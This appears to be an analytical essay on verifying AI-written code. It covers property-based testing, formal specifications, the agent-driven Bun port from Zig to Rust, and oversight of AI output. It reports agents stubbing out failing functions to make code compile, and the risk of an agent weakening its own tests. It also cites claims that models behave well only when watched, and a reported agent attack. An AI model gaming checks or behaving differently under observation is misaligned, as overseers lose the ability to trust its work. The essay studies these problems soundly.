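An ordinary test needs an expected answer for every input. Property-based testing replaces those answers with a rule that must hold for any input, and leaves the computer to choose the inputs. For the bill-sharing function, an obvious rule is that the shares add up to the bill. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, the check takes three lines:

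```python
@given(integers(1, 100_000), integers(1, 20))
def test_total(cents, n):
    assert sum(split(cents, n)) == cents
```

The first line specifies bills of up to 1,000 dollars and groups of up to twenty people. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, and since the first version of `split` gets most bills wrong, it will almost certainly find a failure. It then tries simpler inputs that still fail, and ends with one cent split between two people, where each person owes nothing and the cent is lost.

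Checking only that the shares add up to the total can miss a faulty version of `split`. Ordinary division gives three people 33.33… cents each for a dollar, and Python rounds the sum of these shares to exactly 100, so that version passes on this input. The programmer also needs to check that every share is a whole number of cents, that there is one share per person, and that no two shares differ by more than a cent. The corrected version of `split` satisfies all of these rules.

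But it breaks a rule about refunds. When a group cancels a bill, everyone should get back what they paid:

```python
assert split(-cents, n) == [-share for share in split(cents, n)]
```

When three friends split a dollar, the corrected function charges them 34, 33 and 33 cents. A refund is a negative amount, and Python rounds the division down, so the function returns 33, 33 and 34 cents. The restaurant breaks even, but the first friend has lost a cent and the third has gained one. Splitting the positive amount and then reversing the signs would fix this. Hypothesis can find the fault within seconds, but only after somebody has thought of the rule that each friend's refund must equal their charge.

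Writing good rules usually takes the most effort. A test that calculates the expected shares with the same formula as the program repeats the program's mistake. The checks run quickly for a small function but can take minutes if each input needs a fresh database.

Property-based tests can also miss rare faults. If a function goes wrong for only one of 100,000 possible amounts, 100 random inputs will miss the fault about 99.9% of the time. Hypothesis favors values that often cause trouble, such as zero, but it cannot identify in advance an arbitrary bill amount, such as $777.77, that a program treats differently.

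*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent built on Claude Code that does most of this work. A person gives the agent a Python file, a package such as NumPy, or a single function, and the agent chooses what to test, proposes rules and writes them as Hypothesis tests. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the rule is wrong. If it decides the rule is wrong, it revises the test and tries again. Otherwise it writes a report with a short script that reproduces the bug and, sometimes, a patch. The paper reports that the agent found diverse bugs with few false alarms.

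An agent that misjudges a failure can dismiss a real bug as well as raise a false alarm. Suppose it tries `split` with a group of zero people, and the function crashes. If the agent concludes that empty groups are impossible and stops generating them, the test passes, and the later crash with groups imported from a calendar goes undetected. The false-alarm rate does not count real bugs dismissed this way. The agent also tested packages that people already use, so the results are better evidence about AI-written checks than about defects in AI-written code.

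### Proving a rule for every input

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a program must do. A proof shows that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as having three parts: the code, the specification, and the proof steps that let an automatic verifier confirm that the code meets the specification.

For `split`, the specification might cover every bill of zero cents or more and every group of at least one person. It requires `n` whole-number shares that add up to `cents`, no two of which differ by more than one cent. The corrected function divides the bill into a quotient `q` and a remainder `r`, then returns `r` shares of `q + 1` and `n − r` shares of `q`. The total is

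r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = cents

This line covers every bill and every group size, including those beyond the two million inputs considered earlier. The `n` shares are whole numbers that differ by at most a cent, so the function meets the whole specification. For the first version, the total is only `nq`. A verifier would reject that version because the proof works only when `r` is zero.

The specification also determines how much each share can be. If the smallest share is `m`, every share is `m` or `m + 1`. If `k` shares are `m + 1`, where `k` is less than `n`, the total is `nm + k`. Division with a remainder has only one answer, so `m` must be the quotient `q` and `k` must be the remainder `r`. The specification leaves open only who pays the extra cents.

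Verifiers differ in how much of the proof the programmer has to write. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof work to a solver like the one that found dangerous inputs in Blain and Noiseux's study, but here the solver must show that no bad input exists. The programmer adds hints when the solver can't finish the proof. In Lean, the programmer writes a sequence of commands that build the proof step by step. *AlgoVeri* tests language models in all three systems.

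The specification requires a group to have at least one person, so `split` can still crash on an empty group. However, the verifier also checks that any verified code calling `split` meets this condition. If an agent later adds the calendar import without ruling out empty groups, verification fails before anyone merges the change. An ordinary test suite would catch the mistake only if someone had thought to test importing an empty group.

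A proof covers only what the specification mentions. The password function in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark returned the right result but revealed usernames by returning it too quickly, and it would still satisfy a specification that covered only its results. A proof also relies on assumptions about the rest of the system, such as the compiler and any unverified libraries.

Writing the code, specification and proof by hand is slow, as *VERINA* (2025) notes, so researchers want models to do it. VERINA is a Lean benchmark that can test a model on each part alone or on combinations of them, and people have verified its examples. Some earlier benchmarks, including Clover, merged specification and proof into one task, which makes it harder to tell which part a model got wrong.

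The separation matters because a weak specification is easier to satisfy. If a developer trains a model to produce programs that pass verification and lets it write its own specifications, the training rewards it for leaving out difficult rules. This is the same problem as letting an agent weaken its own tests, but a proof can make the result look more trustworthy.

### Judging the specification

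Suppose the specification for `split` requires only that the shares add up to the bill. A verifier would accept this function:

```python
def split(cents, n):
    return [cents] + [0] * (n - 1)
```

The code makes the first person pay for everyone. The proof is valid for every bill, so further checking against the same specification would not reveal the problem.

Before trusting a specification, a reviewer can try it on some answers that are clearly right and some that are clearly wrong. This table shows an example for splitting a dollar three ways.

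| Proposed shares | Right total only | Right total and one share each | Also within one cent of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 100 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 100, 0, 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 34, 33, 33 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 33, 33, 34 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A tool could generate the wrong answers by running mutants of the program. If the specification accepts many mutants that people would consider faulty, it is probably missing a rule.

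Reading a specification instead of the code saves work only if the specification is simpler. The specification for `split` is longer than the function. For a program that sorts a list, a reviewer can read two short rules instead of hundreds of lines of code: the output must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input. But the reviewer still has to notice if the second rule is missing, because without it, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

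Earlier experiments suggest that omissions are harmful and hard to notice. Haeri and Ghelichi's tests caught far fewer faulty programs when the specification lacked its rules for invalid inputs, and most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers overlooked a missing range check. Those reviewers were reading code. They might do better with a short list of rules because there is less to read, or worse because a specification gives them no program to run.

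Asking the model to write the specification doesn't avoid the problem if the model works from the same request. More than half of the vulnerabilities in Deng and colleagues' audit violated a security rule that the request had left out. A specification based on such a request could easily leave out the same rule, and the proof would then confirm that the insecure program met its specification.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

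When programmers translate a program into another language, the original is close to a specification, because the new version should do what it did. The largest public translation by AI agents is of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it.

Jarred Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he originally wrote Bun in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Bun often released memory too early, twice or not at all, which led to crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In effect, it checks the program against a small, fixed specification about memory at every build, so the move to Rust was an attempt to get a stronger automatic check.

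The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. In May 2026, Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate it in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. He was the only engineer supervising them. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

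He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the process on three files. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. In one case they found that new code that compiled and looked plausible would release the same memory twice.

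The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, they began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours. The agents then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

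### What Bun's tests could establish

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run the program from outside, so the same tests could be used on both versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that the agents did not delete or skip any tests, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. Passing them is good evidence that the Rust version behaves as intended in the situations they cover, but much weaker evidence about other situations or about memory errors that don't change a test's result.

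Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same test suite had failed to catch the many bugs in the Zig version, and he asks why it should be enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig and had a strained relationship with Bun, while Sumner works for the company that makes Claude, so each has a stake in the answer.

Kelley is right that the suite misses bugs, but judging any suite by the bugs in a released program underestimates it, because developers fix the bugs that tests catch before release. A suite that catches 90% of all mistakes would look useless to someone who saw only the remaining 10%. Still, if the translation introduced 1,000 faults, that suite would miss 100 of them. Some of the agents' repairs may also have satisfied a test without fixing the fault.

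Whether the code was unreviewed depends on what counts as review. Two copies of Claude checked every line before the agents saved it. Sumner says he read much of the code himself alongside the Zig original, and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences. He does not claim that any person read all of it.

The two also disagree about whether Bun fuzzed the Zig version. Sumner writes that Bun was already fuzzing its functions around the clock, whereas Kelley recalls the Bun team telling him they did no fuzzing.

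### Defects reported since the port

By 8 July, when Sumner published his account, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, though it includes only faults noticed before the first stable release. Some people were already using the new version through Claude Code, which had shipped with it since 17 June. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found the unreleased version number in his own copy.

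Sumner describes four of the faults in detail, and most came from code that looks alike in the two languages but behaves differently.

- An instruction that updated the development server's list of files sat inside a check called `debug_assert!`. Rust removes these checks from the version that users get, so the update disappeared with it. The developers' own version worked.
- The old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, and the new one crashed.
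- An agent had set a storage limit to a temporary value and noted this in a comment. The value stayed, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit.
- Some package names appeared with an extra letter.

A property-based test could have found the second fault quickly by generating files of random length, about half of which would have an odd number of bytes, and comparing the two versions. The storage limit is much harder to catch this way, because a test would need over 270,000 filenames. But anyone who read the comment and asked whether the value was final could have found the limit. Either the AI reviewers didn't ask or nobody acted on the answer.

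Memory safety improved, but only partly. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB in the last Zig release to 609 MB. However, Rust lets programmers switch off some of the compiler's checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated count from a week after the merge, found 13,365 such blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code.

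The audit also found functions that were labeled safe but weren't. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), someone reported one of these on GitHub in May. It could leave the program pointing at memory it had already released, a kind of mistake the port was supposed to prevent. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which warns programmers to check how they use it but doesn't make it safer.

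The number of unsafe blocks alone can't show that Bun's port from Zig to Rust failed to deliver the promised safety, though Tero Piirainen takes it as a sign of that in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. By July, about 4% of the Rust code was inside these blocks, and 78% of the blocks were a single line, often a call to a library in another language. The Zig version had no such markers, so a programmer looking for a memory error had to consider far more of the code.

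After the merge, the team carried out 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. About 100 billion fuzzing runs led to around 15 fixes. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an unofficial summary of the project's changes, counts 36 security fixes in the week of the merge, but some or all of those flaws may have been in the Zig version too.

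The first stable release in Rust came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge and about six weeks later than first announced. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3, along with many new features, so checking the port can't explain the whole wait. Still, writing the code took 11 days, a small part of the time it took to reach users.

Later defects are harder to connect to the port. Version 1.4.1, released two weeks afterwards, fixed 202 issues. Jarred (2026), in *Bun v1.4.1*, describes one of them, an insecure default in how Bun checked a server's identity, but an issue fixed after the port may well have existed before it. The next day's release repaired two faults that 1.4.1, not the translation, had introduced. One of them could make Bun produce programs that ran but calculated wrong values (Dylan, 2026, *Bun v1.4.2*). Piirainen quotes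 Sumner as saying that by August most of Bun's pull requests came from "Claude prompting Claude", so new AI-written changes could keep introducing defects.

The team used a stronger check for its next port, a tool that finds type errors in TypeScript programs. The port passes all 51,210 of the original tool's conformance tests, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests aren't enough for a program this complex. The team therefore took 72 popular open-source projects, deliberately broke their settings, and compared the errors the two tools reported, down to the line and column. Like the comparison of patches in Wang and colleagues' study, this check needs a trusted version to compare against, which a team building a new feature usually doesn't have.

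## Is software an early case of outcomes outrunning human evaluation?

A team without a trusted older version to compare against has to judge a new program by its tests, its reviews and how it runs. Some AI researchers expect a similar difficulty wherever AI takes over work, with people approving results they are less and less able to evaluate. The problem might appear in software first, because agents already write most of the code at some companies.

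### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Reported crimes, for example, are much easier for a police force to count than the crimes it has prevented. The force can lower the number of reported crimes by trial and error, because it can see which strategies work. Preventing crime lowers the count, but so does discouraging people from reporting crimes, and a system rewarded for lowering the count has no reason to prefer prevention. Christiano expects machine learning to make trial and error far more powerful, and so to favor easily measured goals over the ones people care about.

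Christiano thinks people will cope for a while by noticing such problems, improving the measures and banning particular abuses, but that the system will eventually become too complex for people to correct by reasoning about it. They will then make the corrections by trial and error too, which again means pursuing something measurable. People may really be getting richer in the meantime, and there may be no moment when most of them agree that something has gone wrong. In an interview, AXRP (2021), he added that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost all of the AI systems doing the work would not want them reversed. The second half of his post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and hidden defects in code provide little evidence about that argument.

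Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2016 definition from Amodei and colleagues, which is about making good use of limited human oversight, as when a reviewer has too many changes to read. They also cite a 2022 definition from Bowman and colleagues, which is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, as when a reviewer reads a change carefully and still can't judge it. Researchers have made progress in limited experiments, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

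Four things should be true of a piece of code for it to be a clear example of outcomes outrunning evaluation:

1. The people or tests responsible for judging it approve it.
2. It is bad for the people who use or maintain it.
3. Reasonable effort would not have revealed this.
4. Its later consequences do not lead anyone to correct it in time.

Approving faulty code doesn't by itself show that outcomes have outrun human evaluation, because a second look might have revealed the fault, or somebody might fix it before it does much harm. How much checking is reasonable depends on the stakes. An hour-long check that finds a fault in one change out of 50 is worth doing if the average fault would take more than 50 hours to deal with later.

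### Applying the conditions to code

Teams approve a lot of bad code. In METR's study, maintainers rejected roughly half of the patches that passed their tests, and in the latest security benchmark at least two thirds of each model's working solutions were open to attack. It is harder to show that reasonable effort would have failed to catch the defects and that correction came too late. Four cases described earlier differ on these points.

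| Fault | Could reasonable effort have found it? | Did somebody correct it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The cent that `split` loses | Yes, by testing an amount that doesn't divide evenly | Probably, because the restaurant's accounts wouldn't balance |
| Weak database rules on Lovable's sites | Yes, by trying to read another user's data | Only if the fix came before an attacker |
| Bun's limit on long filenames | Yes, by reading the comment next to it | Mostly, though some projects reached the limit first |
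| The login flaw in curl | Perhaps not, since 25 years of review and testing missed it | It took 25 years |

The curl flaw comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and people wrote it.

Studies of hidden defects are unlikely to produce a clearer example, because researchers must find a defect before they can count it. But the studies do show that extra effort often finds more defects. Reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study found far more vulnerabilities when asked to focus on security, and in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 identified most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

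But effort that is reasonable for one change may be impossible for all of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By September, the company's figure for code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, though the two figures may not be based on the same measure of code. If reading a colleague's output took half an hour a day in 2024, it would take four hours at eight times the volume and more than 22 hours at 45 times.

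A company in this position could miss defects that a careful reader would find, because nobody has time to read the code closely. In this sense, software is already an early case of output outrunning evaluation. There is much less evidence that AI-written code has become too difficult for people to judge.

### What people at AI companies say about reading code

Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, and calls human review a new bottleneck. Review could not slow the company down if most changes skipped it, so people were probably still reviewing a good deal of code in June. One employee had not written any code for about five months, but they may still have been reading it. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

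In July, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a process with less human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues summarize his list of steps toward full use of AI, in which Anthropic was on step 3 and pushing toward step 4. At step 3, automated reviews check the agents' work and people handle only the exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

OpenAI researchers have been more direct. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), Daniel Selsam writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore and argues that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. The researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model Astra to read what the first one produced.

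Other OpenAI staff describe closer supervision. At a November conference, Brian Yang explained how agents had built the company's ChatGPT advertising product without human-written code. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), the process included batched reviews of pull requests and several layers of tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Jakub Pachocki would not yet let AI design a whole complex system.

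Some teams are deliberately giving up reading code line by line. Tibo Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said on a podcast that an automated security check examines every pull request at the company and can block it. He predicts in 龙玥's *Codex主管Tibo* that automatic tools will take over checks of correctness and security, leaving people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making. He calls the AI reviewers superhuman, but he has a stake in that claim because he runs the product. At the software company StrongDM, a team builds programs without looking at the code and tests them against simulated copies of services such as Slack, as Willison describes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*.

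These accounts show that some experienced people now read very little code, but not how much merged code goes unread. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

Anthropic's evidence that Claude's code works has a related weakness. The company says its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks also rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude does the scoring, and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. Corrections would become rarer if Claude improved, but also if staff checked less. Claude's scores on outside benchmarks rose too, so much of the improvement is probably real, but it's impossible to distinguish the two causes from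 the drop in corrections alone.

### Four objections

People approved defective code long before AI could write it. Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company considers the engineers who wrote that code among the best in the world at what they do. If even they missed such bugs, hidden defects in AI-written code may not be a new problem.

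The reply is that more code brings more defects even if the defect rate stays the same, and that human authors usually have some understanding of their code, which reviewers can draw on. But as the objection implies, a high defect rate is not enough to support Christiano's argument. If his argument is right, the gap between approval and quality should also widen as AI improves, and the evidence for this is mixed. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were falling further behind test scores, and in Endor Labs' results for Claude Code, a slightly smaller share of the newer model's working solutions was insecure.

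Another objection is that software is unusually easy to correct. A team can run a program thousands of times before release, give a new version to 1% of its users, and go back to the old one within minutes if errors rise. Christiano's worry about changes that nobody can reverse therefore seems to have little bearing on ordinary programming.

But a rollback restores the code and can't take back data that an attacker has copied. Rolling back also gets harder as other work comes to depend on the change. If the bill-sharing team withdraws its refund feature after three months, it must also repair every report that relies on negative amounts. Flaws in code used to develop AI are even harder to undo. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such a flaw can affect the trained model, where it may be undetectable, and that removing it requires retraining the model. So the objection is strong for a restaurant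 app and weaker for AI companies' own research code, much of which agents now write.

AI can also find defects that people have missed. In the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic. A person can often confirm that an attack works in minutes, even if no person would have found it. People can therefore use the model without simply trusting it, even though it is better than they are at finding flaws.

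However, finding a flaw does not fix it, and Anthropic itself says the bottleneck has moved to patching. A demonstration can prove that a flaw exists, but not that none remain or that a design will be easy to change. Automated review would also have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind the claude.ai incidents. Even so, the ability to find flaws is a good reason to expect better evaluation of faults that a test or attack can demonstrate. Christiano is most pessimistic about cases where a system actively tries to get past its checkers, and accidental mistakes don't involve such an attempt.

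The last objection is that reverts did not become a larger share of pull requests at the company that doubled its output, even though human review declined there, according to He and colleagues' records.

Reverts reflect only the faults somebody noticed, and Christiano expects easily measured results to look good for a long time. A steady revert rate is therefore only weak evidence against his view, and it doesn't support it either. Because his argument fits both good and bad revert rates, it needs a better test. A company could pick 50 merged changes at random each quarter and have experts spend a full day on each. If the experts found more defects over time while reverts stayed flat, that would support Christiano's view. If both stayed flat, that would count against it, at least for defects an expert can find in a day.

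### Why software may mislead

In software, a bad decision often shows within days. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day and a typical fault takes two days to appear. The team will have made 40 changes by the time it learns from the first. A health agency that approves 20 treatments a year, with harm that takes five years to appear, will have approved 100 before it learns from the first. If AI makes both ten times as fast but faults and harm take as long as before to appear, the team will have made 400 changes and the agency will have approved 1,000 treatments. The team can probably undo its changes, but the agency can't undo treatments patients have already received. Anthropic acknowledges that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

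Other results are unclear as well as slow to appear. Someone who takes political advice from a chatbot may never find out whether it helped them work out the truth or just persuaded them. Success in evaluating software would be weak evidence that people can evaluate such advice, because bad advice doesn't produce anything like a failed test or a crash.

Tests of an AI system's own behavior may fail for another reason. Selsam argues that models increasingly recognize when people are watching them, and will behave well in tests however they would act otherwise. He expects scores for alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match what people intend, to rise as scores on other benchmarks do. The `split` function, by contrast, returns the same answer whether or not anyone is testing it. If Selsam is right, methods that work for ordinary code could give false confidence about the models that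 write it. He offers this as a forecast, and cites recent attacks by groups of agents as evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended.

The volume problem has already spread beyond code review. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had so much evidence that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyze it.

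An experiment at Anthropic shows how a measured success in research can shrink when people test it elsewhere. Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how far it moved the strong model from the weak supervisor's own performance toward the performance it reached when trained on correct answers:

share of gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − weak supervisor's score)

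Recovering half the gap between a weak score of 60 and a best score of 90, for example, means scoring 75. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic releases. People found this out because they could try the method on larger models, a check that slower fields often lack.

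Software could also make the general problem look worse than it is. One wrong character can break a program, and attackers search for the single input that triggers a flaw, while a small error in a business report often does no harm. A hospital can't perform 45 times as many operations just by giving its staff better software, so its reviewers face less growth in volume. Developers may have trained coding models especially hard to pass tests, because tests give an automatic score. Models may do less of this kind of gaming in fields without such a score, though those trained on people's ratings could learn to please the raters instead.

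### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check directly whether people understand the AI-written work they approve. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. It may consist of hundreds of pull requests. The auditors study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes.

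The meeting resembles the oral defense of a thesis. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use an AI tool to display files but not to analyze them or produce answers. Nobody has to know everything, but each important part must have at least one person who can answer for it. The auditors don't expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

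A contribution can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, no system that depends on it can be released, even internally, until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its right to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Contributors can appeal, and the company is not allowed to punish individuals for a failed audit.

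Auditors could examine only a small sample. If a share `f` of all contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in `n` random audits is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 25% failing and 17 audits, this is 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for other cases:

| Share that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
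|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of audits needed barely depends on how much the company produces, which helps when output is growing so fast. At a 25% failure rate, 17 audits will find about four failures whether the company makes 100 contributions a quarter or 1,000. But about 21 other misunderstood contributions will go ahead at the smaller company, and about 246 at the larger one. The audits can show that staff are losing track of the work, but they can't screen every contribution.

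Even if all 17 audits pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. The table's figures also hold only if auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching at least one in 17 audits falls from 99% to about 90%.

Passing an audit doesn't prove that the code is correct, because people can confidently explain a program they misunderstand. The author of `split` might describe the division correctly and never mention the lost cent. An auditor who asked what happens when the bill doesn't divide evenly would probably expose the error, so the result depends heavily on what the auditors ask.

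Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a 22-audit pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training and arranging access. The auditors' share is about 45 hours per audit, and the total equals two auditors working full-time for three months. The money would be minor for a leading AI company, but few people have the expertise, and a failed audit could delay a release. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access may also hesitate to fail it.

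Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading AI company. The proposed pilot would not stop any releases. Among other things, it would test whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to show that they didn't. A pilot could reduce this doubt by also auditing volunteers who did not work on a contribution and were given one day to study it. The audit would be too easy if these volunteers also passed.

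Some of the necessary access now exists. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin working inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include discussions with employees, which auditors could extend to test how well those employees understand the code they approve.
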